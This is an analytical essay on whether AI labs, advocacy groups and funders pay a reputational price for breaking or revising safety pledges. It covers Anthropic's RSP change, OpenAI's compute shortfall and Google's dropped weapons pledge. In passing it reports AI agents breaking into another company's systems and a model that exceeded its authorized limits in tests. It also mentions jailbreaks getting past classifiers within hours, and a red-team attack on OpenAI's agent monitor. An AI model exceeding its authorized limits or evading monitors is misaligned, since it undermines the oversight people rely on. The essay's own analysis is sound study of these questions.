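Outsiders had no way to check OpenAI's best-known broken pledge, unlike Anthropic's. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close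 to the promised share.

Here the staff were the audience that withdrew support, most visibly when Leike left and soon joined Anthropic. But he would probably have been unhappy with an under-resourced team even if OpenAI had never named a figure, so his departure was largely a result of the policy rather than of the broken pledge. The pledge also gave reporters a number to compare with what the team received. Investors did not seem to mind, as OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion in early 2024 to $157 billion that October.

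Google's pledge was public and easy to check. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles with a list of purposes it would not pursue AI for, including for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 it removed that list. In a joint post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead it.

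Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by about 7% the day after Google dropped the pledge. But Alphabet had also reported its quarterly results on the day of the change, with disappointing growth in cloud computing and a much larger spending plan than investors expected, so the fall doesn't show whether investors penalized the company for dropping the pledge. Staff reacted more slowly. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London had sought to join a union, partly because of the dropped pledge.

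Google's staff forced the company to change course in 2018, when it had no such pledge to break, but not in 2025, when it did. This suggests that they cared more about the military work itself than about the company's consistency. But staff also had more to fear from protesting in 2025, because Google had fired about 50 people the year before after protests over its work for the Israeli government.

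### Holding firm against the Department of War

Two days after it published the new RSP, Anthropic publicly refused to drop two other commitments. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. When the department's deadline passed on 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could force military contractors to stop using Claude. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

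Consumers rewarded Anthropic and punished OpenAI, at least for a few days. Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States. Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on 28 February at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to figures from the analytics company Sensor Tower reported by TechCrunch. Without the usual number of deletions, it is impossible to tell how many people left. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy," and OpenAI amended its terms.

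Some of OpenAI's critics objected to military uses of AI regardless of what the company had said before. Others thought OpenAI was being inconsistent, because Altman had just said that it shared Anthropic's limits. Nobody measured the two groups separately. Anthropic's reward is ambiguous in the same way, since people could have admired it for keeping its word or simply for opposing surveillance.

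The government, Anthropic's counterpart in this dispute, imposed the largest penalty for holding firm, although a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation in March. The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, a little over 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, but the designation threatened much more. Anthropic accepted a serious risk to keep one commitment in the same week that it gave up another.

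The timing also makes the revenue figures poor evidence on the RSP. They cover 12 February to 6 April, which includes both the broken promise and the popular stand Anthropic took the same week, and the stand could easily have hidden the effect of the broken promise. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for the stand while criticizing the company over the RSP. He put more hope in a lab taking a particular stand now than in its promise to take one later.

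### New pledges after a broken one

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside the labs, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed and pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who owns the rival lab xAI, posted "Dario is right." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

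The pledge goes beyond the policy Anthropic published in July. That policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed important information from the public copy, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Karnofsky had explained in February that Anthropic was reluctant to promise more because few qualified organizations were independent enough, and because an unreasonable judgment would be hard to answer when the public trusted the reviewer and the evidence was secret. The reviewer's power to embarrass the company, which worried him, would also make the new pledge credible, because it ties a lab's hands more tightly than grading its own goals does.

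Evaluators inside a lab would also make breaches easier to detect. Outsiders learned that OpenAI had not delivered its promised computing power only when people talked to a reporter. An evaluator with access to the relevant records could have reported this much earlier. However, a lab that chooses its evaluators can choose lenient ones, and it can end the arrangement, though doing so would at least be public.

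How much anyone should trust the new pledge depends on how hard it is to keep. Suppose a reader in 2025 thought there was a 70% chance that Anthropic was reliable, meaning it keeps nine in ten of its difficult promises, and a 30% chance that it was unreliable and keeps three in ten. She would have put the chance that it would keep its next difficult promise at 72%. After seeing it break one, she should lower the chance that it is reliable to 25%, and the chance that it keeps the next one to 45%.

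If both kinds of company keep easy promises 95% of the time, she can believe an easy promise as much as before. But watching Anthropic keep one would leave her estimate that it is reliable at 25%, because an unreliable company would be just as likely to keep it. Admitting evaluators is fairly easy until one of them objects to a profitable release, so the pledge to admit them will do little to restore trust before then. Mowshowitz set a harder test in April, when he promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important sacrifice to itself.

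By late September, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Mowshowitz found this kind of present action more persuasive than promises. But OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, so fear of further incidents may explain the decision better than any pledge.

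On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it morally binding and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. If a company stops complying, any penalty will have to come from that person or from the company's staff, customers and critics.

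## Whether advocacy groups and funders pay for changing position

An AI lab can lose its critics' trust while its revenue doubles, because its customers pay for models that work. An advocacy or research group gets its income from people who share its aims and trust its judgment, and its influence depends on officials and journalists trusting that judgment too. It therefore risks more than a lab does by reversing its position, but outsiders are less likely to see it punished.

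### Few donors and attentive allies

Advocacy groups and funders meet most of the conditions for an audience cost more easily than labs do. Their allies read their papers and remember what they said, so someone usually notices when they drop a position. Their donors and allies can also withdraw support the groups need. However, most of these groups take positions and make forecasts rather than promises, so their audience may not see a change as a broken promise.

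Having few donors also changes the form a punishment takes. Suppose a change of position gives each of a group's donors a 5% chance of leaving, so the group expects to lose 5% of its income. The table compares a group with 10,000 small donors to groups with four large donors who give equal amounts.

| Donors | Loses nothing | Loses a quarter or more | Loses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 small donors | 0% | 0% | 0% |
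| Four large donors who decide separately | 81% | 19% | Almost never |
| Four large donors who all decide together | 95% | 5% | 5% |

A group with many donors loses about 5% of its funding each time it changes position, and its accounts would show the loss. A group with four donors usually loses nothing and occasionally loses a great deal. If the four act together, so that the group has a 5% chance of losing them all, a researcher who looked at ten such groups after a reversal would have a 60% chance of finding no loss. A director who would have to close the office if all four left may fear that 5% chance more than a certain loss of 5%.

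Large donors to AI safety talk privately. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who invested early in Anthropic, has said that he spoke to Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around the time he was deciding whether to invest. Habryka once evaluated grants to METR and to Apollo Research, another organization that tests AI models. He remembers hopes for RSPs as central to the case for funding both. If a donor had stopped funding one of them when those hopes failed, people outside such conversations would probably never have heard about it.

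With so few funders, researchers can sometimes infer why one stopped supporting a group, because some large funders publish lists of their grants. Researchers cannot ask every voter whether she disliked a president's new policy or his change of mind. Suppose a group switches to supporting a licensing law and a funder then drops it. If the funder still supports other groups that have always favored licensing, it was probably punishing the switch or doubting the group's competence. If it funds nobody who supports licensing, it probably disagreed with the new view. The lists are incomplete, though. Tallinn has said that about half of his giving does not appear on the page of the fund he uses.

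Some donors may also have a stake in the labs. Karnofsky wrote that impartial outside reviewers for Anthropic were hard to find, partly because the company's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might review it. If a nonprofit lost such donors by growing more critical of Anthropic, the donors would be reacting to its new view rather than to the change itself.

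### Supporters of if-then commitments

In 2023 many people outside the labs advocated if-then commitments as an alternative to an immediate pause. They argued that people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was could still agree that a lab should not build a system once tests showed it to be very dangerous. They also argued that a conditional pause would provoke less opposition and would not require anyone to stop what they were already doing. According to *Have we already lost?* (2026), voluntary conditional commitments were the leading approach to buying time in the safety community's plans in mid-2024.

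The policies had critics from the start. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) predicted that the framework would do harm by default and proposed building on established risk management instead. It also questioned the common reply that these were first versions that would become more ambitious, and asked for evidence that any industry had tightened its own rules that way within five years.

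After Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, some supporters conceded publicly. In April 2026, someone who had helped write the original blog post on RSPs wrote in the second part of *Have we already lost?* that the post's vision "seems unlikely to work." The reasons were that most companies had copied Anthropic's policy in weaker form, many of the copies never mentioned withdrawing a model, xAI had plausibly broken its policy already, and Anthropic had now loosened its own. Another participant in the debate told Habryka that his view of RSPs had held up better and promised to write more about the mistake, but still rejected significant parts of his argument.

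Neither seems to have suffered much for changing position. Readers of *Have we already lost?* objected to other passages, such as its description of the Trump administration as stupid and corrupt, which one reader thought would alienate half the country. Habryka called the whole effort on conditional commitments a huge waste of resources and urged people to reconsider their jobs, but he was criticizing the plan rather than the change of position. He reserved his anger for Anthropic employees who had insisted that the policy was binding, and he appreciated METR's staff for calling more directly for regulation. This fits the research on politicians, which found that people did not punish a politician for moving closer to the view those people held.

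Mowshowitz did propose that people who had expected the commitments to hold should lose "Bayes points," an informal credit that his readers award for accurate predictions, and that those who had doubted them should gain some. But a supporter who never admits the error should lose as many points as one who does, because the prediction failed either way. An audience cost would be any further loss for changing sides. The scientists in Fetterman and Sassenberg's study thought better of a colleague who admitted being wrong than of one who refused to, and the reaction to these supporters looks similar.

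Critics have to produce their old statements too. When Yudkowsky said he had been right to call Anthropic's policy empty, a reader commenting on Mowshowitz's article looked for where he had said so in advance, found nothing, and asked others for a source. The reader suspected the prediction had been made up afterward. If audiences check both sides this way, critics can't claim credit for warnings they never gave.

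After Habryka praised Karnofsky as consistent, another commenter disagreed, citing a report on if-then commitments that Karnofsky wrote before he joined Anthropic. Karnofsky replied that his past writing had presented such commitments as a route to government policy and had generally discussed escape clauses. The commenter accepted that the report did not explicitly promise a unilateral pause. But its definition included delaying AI development if the safeguards were not ready, and the commenter thought it would be odd if that meant delaying only when other companies did the same. A later passage of the report does suggest an escape clause for cases where someone who is not keeping such commitments is close to building more capable models. Having written this exception in advance gave Karnofsky an answer to the charge of inconsistency. It helped Anthropic less, because Habryka remembered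 its employees presenting the policy to him without any such condition.

### What METR lost

METR was more exposed than any individual supporter because it had helped develop RSPs and promoted them under its own name. Habryka guessed that around 60% of the safety community's talent and funding had moved toward plans built on tests and conditional commitments. Karnofsky disputed this, saying that interest in testing models had come before the idea of if-then commitments and had always attracted more resources.

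METR had also begun to change well before February 2026. One participant in the debate thought both METR and Apollo had moved away from the strategy at least a year earlier. Habryka said he was now confused about how METR expected its work to make a difference. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, answered that its broad aims of finding out how dangerous AI systems are and explaining it neutrally had been fairly constant. She added that her memory was not great and she might once have emphasized conditional commitments more.

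By October 2026 the labs were still giving METR access. It was reviewing parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report, and one of its employees and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. Chris Painter of METR had testified to the US Senate. Labs and legislators, at least, were still consulting METR. Its donors could have reacted differently in private, and METR's activities are little evidence either way.

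METR probably suffered little because its main skill has more than one use. The tests that were supposed to trigger a pause can also inform legislators and the public. Habryka regretted the money spent on RSPs, but said he was glad that people deciding to work at such organizations had thought about how gracefully the plan would fail. A group that exists only to campaign for one policy has no such fallback and would have to ask its donors to fund something different.

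In the same debate, two people revised smaller claims under pressure. Habryka had said that most safety work at Anthropic revolved around the RSP, but he cut his estimate to between 15% and 20% after Karnofsky objected. Barnes had said that METR had hired only two or three people from full-time technical work on AI safety. After a commenter named 14 staff members with years of involvement in the field, Barnes narrowed her claim and called her original wording an overstatement. Neither correction did any visible harm, but both show how closely allies read, since few of a lab's customers would have checked the work history of its staff.

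Outsiders can also lose credibility when someone else reverses position. Karnofsky expected a company with little real interest in safety to abandon its commitments once they became inconvenient, damaging the credibility of "safety people generally." An advocate who has told legislators that companies will keep their pledges looks naive when a company breaks one, even if she has never changed her mind.

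It is debatable whether the supporters had to back down at all. Karnofsky thought that events had weakened the case for pausing immediately even more. He saw almost no appetite for a pause, whereas companies had begun testing for dangerous capabilities and California and the European Union had adopted rules with similar elements. Habryka answered that he had never expected a sudden pause in 2023, and that his alternatives were measures such as legal liability and limits on building data centers. Both sides claimed that events had supported them, so the audience had no agreement about which side had lost and should be punished.

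### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, took a more visible risk in April 2025 when it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Several of its authors thought the most likely date was somewhat later, but people who heard only the title were unlikely to know that.

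Later in 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected the critical point around 2030. Opponents immediately used this against the scenario, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, suggested renaming it. In April 2026 the project moved its dates earlier again.

A good forecaster should revise her forecast often, and readers shouldn't be able to predict the direction of each revision. If she expects a breakthrough in 2030, next year's evidence might be equally likely to move her estimate to 2028 or to 2032. If her revisions always went the same way, readers could predict the next one, and she should already have made it. Yudkowsky made a related point after the RSP change, when he asked people not to always be surprised in the same direction. The project lengthened its estimate and then shortened it, which looks more like following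 the evidence than retreating from an embarrassing claim.

But opponents of regulation gain more when the estimate gets longer. They can quote a later date as a sign that there is no hurry, but if the date moves earlier they have only the weaker complaint that the forecasts keep changing. The project can therefore lose credibility by lengthening its estimate and fail to recover it by shortening the estimate again, even when both revisions are justified.

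AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), subtitled *Plan A*, describes the United States and China acting together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction." A recommendation is safer than a forecast because it can't be proved wrong when a date passes. The title is still risky, because someone who compares only the two scenarios' titles might think the project had put off its prediction by 13 years. In the new scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the governments had not acted.

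Critics still held the project's earlier dates against it. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), reported that the loudest objection to the plan was that superintelligence is not coming soon, so nobody should make large sacrifices to delay it. At the extreme, Joshua Saxe wondered why people had not learned from what had failed to happen. Saxe seems to object to both the forecasts and the forecasters, and his comment does not show whether he would have respected them more if they had never revised a date. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is decades away would reject the plan even from a group with a perfect record.

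Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, also contributed to the newer scenario *Plan A*, but the project left his name off it. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he explained that he had written less of it and that leaving his name off would let him discuss it as he liked "with less PR blowback." He had not changed his view and said he was still proud of his part. He expected that having his name on the scenario would restrict what he could say about it, and he avoided this in advance, as leaders do when they keep a threat vague.

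It is unknown whether the revisions lost the project any money. It was able to spend most of the following year on the new scenario, so it must have kept at least some of its funders. The rest of the evidence is anecdotal and consists of remarks by a few well-known people, most of whom already had a view on AI.

### A campaign group that changed its demand

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, has asked for two quite different things. Its open letter of March 2023 called on all labs to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no lab paused. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

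The new demand was narrower, because it did not cover ordinary AI models, and much tougher, because it had no end date. By then the labs had released many models stronger than GPT-4, so the original demand no longer made sense. More than 100,000 people signed the new statement. The two signature totals are not comparable, since public concern about AI had grown in between, but they do not suggest that the institute had lost its allies.

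Critics of the Future of Life Institute had mostly objected to what it was asking for. Yudkowsky declined to sign its 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little, and he wrote in TIME that a pause was not enough. Many people in the industry thought even a six-month pause was too much. When the institute moved to a tougher demand, it pleased people like Yudkowsky and confirmed what the industry already thought of it, so neither camp had much reason to complain about inconsistency.

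The institute also has enough money to change its demand without donors' approval. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency that it later valued at about $665 million. Its experience is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a campaign that must raise its budget every year, and comparing its donations before and after the change would reveal very little.

### Who can punish a funder

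In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation expected this partnership, through which it could influence how OpenAI handled safety, to matter more than the money.

People concerned about AI safety have criticized that decision ever since. One complaint is that the community supported OpenAI, felt betrayed, and then made the same mistake with Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. These critics object to the foundation having funded OpenAI at all, so they would hardly blame it for stopping. The grant also ended on schedule, so the foundation could stop paying without breaking a pledge.

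Anthropic's early investors face a different charge. Moskovitz and Tallinn took part in its first funding round in 2021, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX later bought $500 million of non-voting shares. Some critics say Anthropic's leaders encouraged the early belief that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. If so, the investors, like the outside supporters of RSPs, lent their reputations to an expectation that someone else then disappointed.

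Tallinn has said publicly that people often ask him why he invests in AI if he is worried about it, and that this is a fair criticism. His policy was to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that well-known founders can easily raise money without him, that he can give more when his investments do well, and that safety work needs his money most if AI advances quickly. He also said that a world in which he had declined to invest did not look obviously better to him.

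One critic wanted Tallinn to publish his concerns about a company before investing in it, so that job applicants would know what to watch for and the company's executives would be easier to hold to account. In effect, the critic was asking a funder to create an audience cost for itself by putting a position on record. The critic also warned that investing makes it socially harder to speak out later. Tallinn replied that he hardly ever had such concerns outside AI. When the same critic objected to his grant fund's published priorities, Tallinn thanked him and passed the comments on to the people updating the priorities.

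Tallinn did not obviously lose anything from this. Grants from the fund he uses rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he said that difficulty selling his shares was one limit on his giving. Those figures reflect how much he could give and don't measure whether people lost respect for him. The people with the best reason to complain were often applying for his money, so they had little support to withdraw.

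Wei Dai, another member of the safety community, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of the company's plans or become biased in its favor. Funders who worry about having to take back an endorsement may never give one, so the funders who publicly back a company are disproportionately those who worry less. Here too, the selection problem makes funders' audience costs look smaller than they are.

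Politicians and the press don't depend on a funder's money, so they are freer to attack it, but they often object to its aims rather than to its inconsistency. *Have we already lost?* complains that some members of the Trump administration treat all of AI safety as an attempt by Anthropic to capture its regulators. An official who believes that will find the grants and investments useful evidence of a connection, whether or not the funders have been consistent. A foundation could please such an official by abandoning AI safety, so he would impose no audience cost on it for doing so.

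A funder can still lose its influence over other people's decisions. Tallinn thought it plausible that pointing to investors who cared about safety had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, but he was not sure. If a funder's endorsements often turn out badly, engineers and smaller donors will stop relying on them, and the funder will have to spend money where its recommendation used to be enough.

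Open Philanthropy may also become more exposed to audience costs. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and opened its programs to other donors. When nearly all its money came from one couple, it could change its position on AI by persuading two people. Donors who join because they agree with its current grants can leave if those grants change, and some may care as much about being consulted as about the new policy.

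## When being held to one's word reduces risk, and when it prevents correction

A foundation with many donors will find it harder to change its position on AI than one that answers to a single couple. This helps protect it from changing its mind for bad reasons, but also slows it down when it has good ones. Similarly, a lab that has made a safety pledge may do difficult safety work it would otherwise have skipped because it fears embarrassment, but the same fear can make it slow to admit that its plan was wrong or that its model is dangerous.

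### How embarrassment gets work done

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky called the fear of falling short in public a "forcing function." His best example is Anthropic's defense against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse, in this case with chemical or biological weapons.

Much of the work was coordination. Engineers had to build classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers, into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the partners that also sell Claude to use the same classifiers. Karnofsky thought the declared goal mattered because many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. Later, when someone proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues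 often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

People disagree about how strong the defenses are. Habryka, commenting on Karnofsky's post, thought about ten hours of effort would get past the defenses of basically any model, which is a small obstacle to someone serious about building a weapon. Another commenter replied that Habryka's example involved a chemical weapon, which the defenses did not cover at the time. One of the people behind that example said a later method of getting past the biological defenses had taken more like 40 hours, and that Anthropic had since fixed the vulnerability.

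Neither figure shows what Anthropic would have built without the policy. The main evidence on that is Karnofsky's own account. He had little reason to exaggerate the old policy's achievements, since he had spent a year trying to replace it, but he did want readers to believe that public goals would keep working. He was unsure whether this goal had deserved so much effort.

The policy had mixed effects on the security of Anthropic's model weights, the files a thief would need to copy Claude. Some staff thought the company was trying to stop even engineers with authorized access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed an easier standard, which the company could probably have met without some of its new measures. Karnofsky worried that the focus on weights had drawn effort away from duller improvements that would protect against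 many kinds of attack.

People generally took the next level to mean protection against state-backed hackers, and the urgency disappeared at that point. The options seemed to be long shots that would probably waste resources or ordinary gradual improvement.

Suppose a company would lose 100 in reputation by missing a public safety target, and the work toward meeting it costs 30. If the work raises the chance of meeting the target from 20% to 80%, it saves 60 on average and is worth doing. If it raises the chance only from 0% to 2%, it saves 2. A penalty ten times larger would raise that saving to 20, which is still less than 30. The company would then face an almost certain loss of 1,000 and have a strong reason to rewrite the target or argue that it did not apply yet.

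Karnofsky concluded that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compared it to running a 5K, where he gets a better time by trying for a personal record than for the world record.

### What a pledge is worth if nobody enforces it

A pledge can also influence people outside the company, such as rivals and legislators. Mowshowitz objected that Karnofsky had treated people's anger over broken commitments as a reason to stop making commitments, when that anger was what had enforced them. If nobody minds when a lab breaks its word, a rival that would slow down in return can't rely on its pledge. Sam Bowman of Anthropic said that the company was trying to work out which firm commitments had the most leverage. Habryka replied that Anthropic could not do this by making firm commitments, because a commitment that a company is only trying out isn't firm.

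Legislators are a harder case. Karnofsky observed that governments find it much easier to require what AI developers already do than what nobody does yet. Mowshowitz argued that this was a reason for labs to commit to more. But Karnofsky was talking about what labs do, and a lab can commit to a pause for years without ever pausing. The laws passed so far support his distinction. According to Williams and Freund, the rules in California, New York and the European Union built on safety frameworks that many labs already had. Karnofsky thought no government had come close to requiring a pause, which no lab had ever tried.

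An unenforced pledge can also mislead people who believe it. Habryka often spoke to people who thought the United States had to beat China to advanced AI. When he told them that China would steal the models, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible. Another commenter, who had discussed this kind of security with funders and policy groups, had never heard anyone mention Anthropic's policy. If Habryka is right, an unenforced pledge that people believe can do more harm than no pledge, because others plan around protection they don't have.

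### Why a company might not declare a threshold crossed

Under the old policy, Anthropic itself judged whether a model had crossed a threshold that could oblige it to pause. Karnofsky described enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund explain the argument that a company that avoids declaring a threshold crossed could mislead the public about the risk.

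Suppose a pause would cost a company 100, and that it would lose 150 if outsiders proved that it had released a model past the threshold without saying so. Even if outsiders always proved such violations, the company would declare the threshold crossed only when it was at least two-thirds sure. If they proved one in three, it would never declare the threshold crossed, because even a company certain that its model was past the threshold would expect to lose only 50 by keeping quiet.

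Now suppose a declaration brings bad publicity, a loss of 10 to the company, but no pause. With the same one-in-three chance of exposure, the company would make the declaration once it was 20% sure.

Anthropic's history fits this pattern. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards although the evidence of danger was ambiguous. Because it had those safeguards, it could be cautious without stopping. The same caution about the next thresholds could have meant pausing for years.

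This is the best argument for Anthropic's Risk Reports, which describe a danger without automatically triggering any action. Karnofsky expected them to be easier to write honestly. But a report that triggers no action may also get less attention. Williams and Freund doubted that a report calling the risk unacceptable but justifying the model's release anyway would provoke the reaction that a pause would. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise slowly, with no single moment that set off alarms.

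A company would face less of this trade-off if someone else decided whether its model had crossed the line. An independent evaluator has no revenue at stake, so a heavy consequence for crossing the line gives it less reason than the company has to conclude that the model hasn't.

### Whether shaming deters pledges

A commenter on LessWrong suggested a watchdog with a "wall of shame" for labs that went back on their safety commitments. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks those commitments, replied that this would discourage labs from making commitments specific enough to break. It would also make a lab that broke three of its ten real commitments look worse than a lab that made none, even though the first is probably safer.

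The commenter then proposed a table that would mark each useful safety measure as never promised, promised or done, so that making a promise would look better than making none. Stein-Perlman called that progress, but thought that almost all commitments were too weak or vague and that critics should focus on other things. He worried more about labs complying with vague policies and still being unsafe than about labs clearly violating good ones.

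The commenter's table includes a reward for making a promise, which matters because a lab's behavior depends on both the reward for pledging and the penalty for breaking the pledge. Suppose times are hard 40% of the time, and keeping a pledge lowers a lab's payoff by 30 in hard times and by nothing in good times. Always keeping the pledge would then lower the payoff by 12 on average. Breaking it in hard times would lower the payoff by 8 on average if the penalty is 20, and by 16 if the penalty is 40.

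| Reward for pledging | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pledges, breaks it in hard times | Makes no pledge |
| 15 | Pledges, breaks it in hard times | Pledges and keeps it |

Under a heavier penalty, the lab makes a pledge and keeps it if the reward for pledging is more than 12. Otherwise, it makes no pledge.

### Why people defend a position they no longer believe

An audience can make people reluctant to change course even if it does not care about broken promises. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modeled a manager who adjusts his investments as he learns more about a project and wants to look like a fast learner. As Li (2007) explains in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, abler managers in the model get more accurate information, and the market judges a manager's ability by how much he changes his investments from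 one period to the next. At first, a large departure from what everyone expected suggests that he knows something, so managers exaggerate their response to new evidence. Later, a large change suggests that his earlier decisions were wrong, so they respond too little.

If research groups behave the same way, a new one will overstate its first findings and an established one will revise its forecasts too little.

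Majumdar and Mukand (2004), in *Policy Gambles*, applied similar reasoning to a government that cares about its reputation because it wants to be re-elected. Early in its term, the government tends to choose policies that are too conservative or too radical. Later, it tends to persist with a policy even when voters can see evidence that the policy has failed.

A simpler model shows why a politician might not change course even when the evidence favors it. In *Why Do Policy Makers Stick to Inefficient Decisions?*, Dur (1999) assumed that a politician learns privately whether his policy has worked, and that voters see only whether he continues or repeals it. Competent politicians design successful policies more often, so when a repeal reveals that a policy failed, voters think less of the politician.

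For example, an institute has spent two years promoting a licensing scheme it designed. Half of all such institutes are competent. Competent ones design a good scheme 80% of the time, and the others 40% of the time. The staff now discover that the scheme would do more harm than good, but donors can't tell.

If donors expect institutes to drop bad schemes, they will think an institute has a 25% chance of being competent if it drops its scheme and a 67% chance if it keeps it. Suppose each percentage point is worth 1 to the institute in donations and influence, and promoting the bad scheme would harm its cause by 20 on the same scale. Dropping the scheme avoids that harm but loses the institute about 42 in donations and influence, so it keeps promoting the scheme.

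Donors may eventually realize that institutes never admit failure. They will then learn nothing when an institute keeps its scheme, and will leave their estimate at 50%. But their estimate of an institute that dropped its scheme would still fall to 25%, and that loss of 25 is more than the harm of 20. In this example, institutes always drop a bad scheme only if the harm is greater than about 42, and sometimes drop it if the harm is between 25 and 42.

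Like the voters in Smith's model, these donors judge competence rather than punish inconsistency. The loss is still an audience cost, because an institute that had never proposed the scheme would have stayed at 50%.

The result depends on the institute knowing more than its donors. If donors already know the scheme has failed, they learn nothing new when the institute drops it. A group can therefore keep some freedom to change course by sharing its evidence as it comes in, as Evidence Action did with GiveWell. This may not always be enough, since the government in Majumdar and Mukand's model persists despite public evidence.

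Kundu's (2016) conference draft, *Policy Reputation and Political Accountability*, models both the good and bad effects of reputation. Politicians who care about the reputation of their policies work harder, but they may persist with an ineffective policy even when changing it would cost almost nothing. Similarly, in Karnofsky's account of Anthropic, the old policy got staff to work on jailbreak defenses but also tied the company to goals he thought were unreasonable. Managers may also delay quitting a project if recognizing its failure would hurt their reputation (Halac and Kremer, 2016).

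A change of mind does not always look bad, however. Li considered what happens if abler people's information also improves faster. Suppose that able forecasters are right 60% of the time on their first guess and 95% on their second, while mediocre ones are right 50% and then 60% of the time. If everyone reported honestly, able forecasters would change their answer 41% of the time and mediocre ones 50%, so a change would look slightly bad. But a mediocre forecaster is less confident in his second guess than an able one, and may repeat his first to look as if he was right all along. If he does this in two out of five cases where his guesses conflict, he changes his answer only 30% of the time, and a change of mind becomes a sign of ability.

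Li found that this can happen when accuracy matters so much to the client's decision that someone who seems excellent earns far more than someone who seems average. If mediocre people's information improves faster than excellent people's, both groups stick to their first answer and the second report is useless. Evidence about AI is accumulating quickly, but Li's favorable case requires the best groups to learn faster than the rest, which is hard to check from outside.

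Li also compared asking an adviser for both an early and a late report with asking only for a late one. A single late report removes the temptation to look consistent, but it loses what the adviser knew earlier. Asking twice is better when the decision needs a very precise estimate, and asking once when the adviser is probably mediocre. Critics who want a lab to name its safety thresholds years ahead face a similar choice, because they learn the lab's intentions early but also give it a position to defend.

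Karnofsky wanted people to judge each change to a safety policy on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. This would remove a reason for keeping a bad policy. But it works only if outsiders can tell good changes from bad ones, and the problem in Dur's model arises because they can't. Drake Thomas, who supported Anthropic's new policy, said he could name three significant complaints about it and expected to see none of them on X. If few people examine the details, a presumption against loosening is a crude substitute for scrutiny.

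Audiences that forgave a lab for every sensible retreat would encourage labs to promise more than they expected to deliver. Similarly, in Ashworth and Ramsay's model, voters who forgave a leader for accepting a good settlement would encourage weaker leaders to make the same demand.

### Five ways to word a stance

The audience cost of changing course depends a good deal on how the organization worded its original stance. The table compares five wordings, using a lab's pause as the example.

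| Wording | What it signals | What retreat costs | Who decides whether the condition is met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional pledge | The lab will pause whatever its rivals do | The most, if people believed it | There is no condition, but the lab may be able to rewrite the pledge |
| Pledge with an escape clause | The lab will pause unless rivals press ahead | Little, if people accept that the clause applies | Usually the lab |
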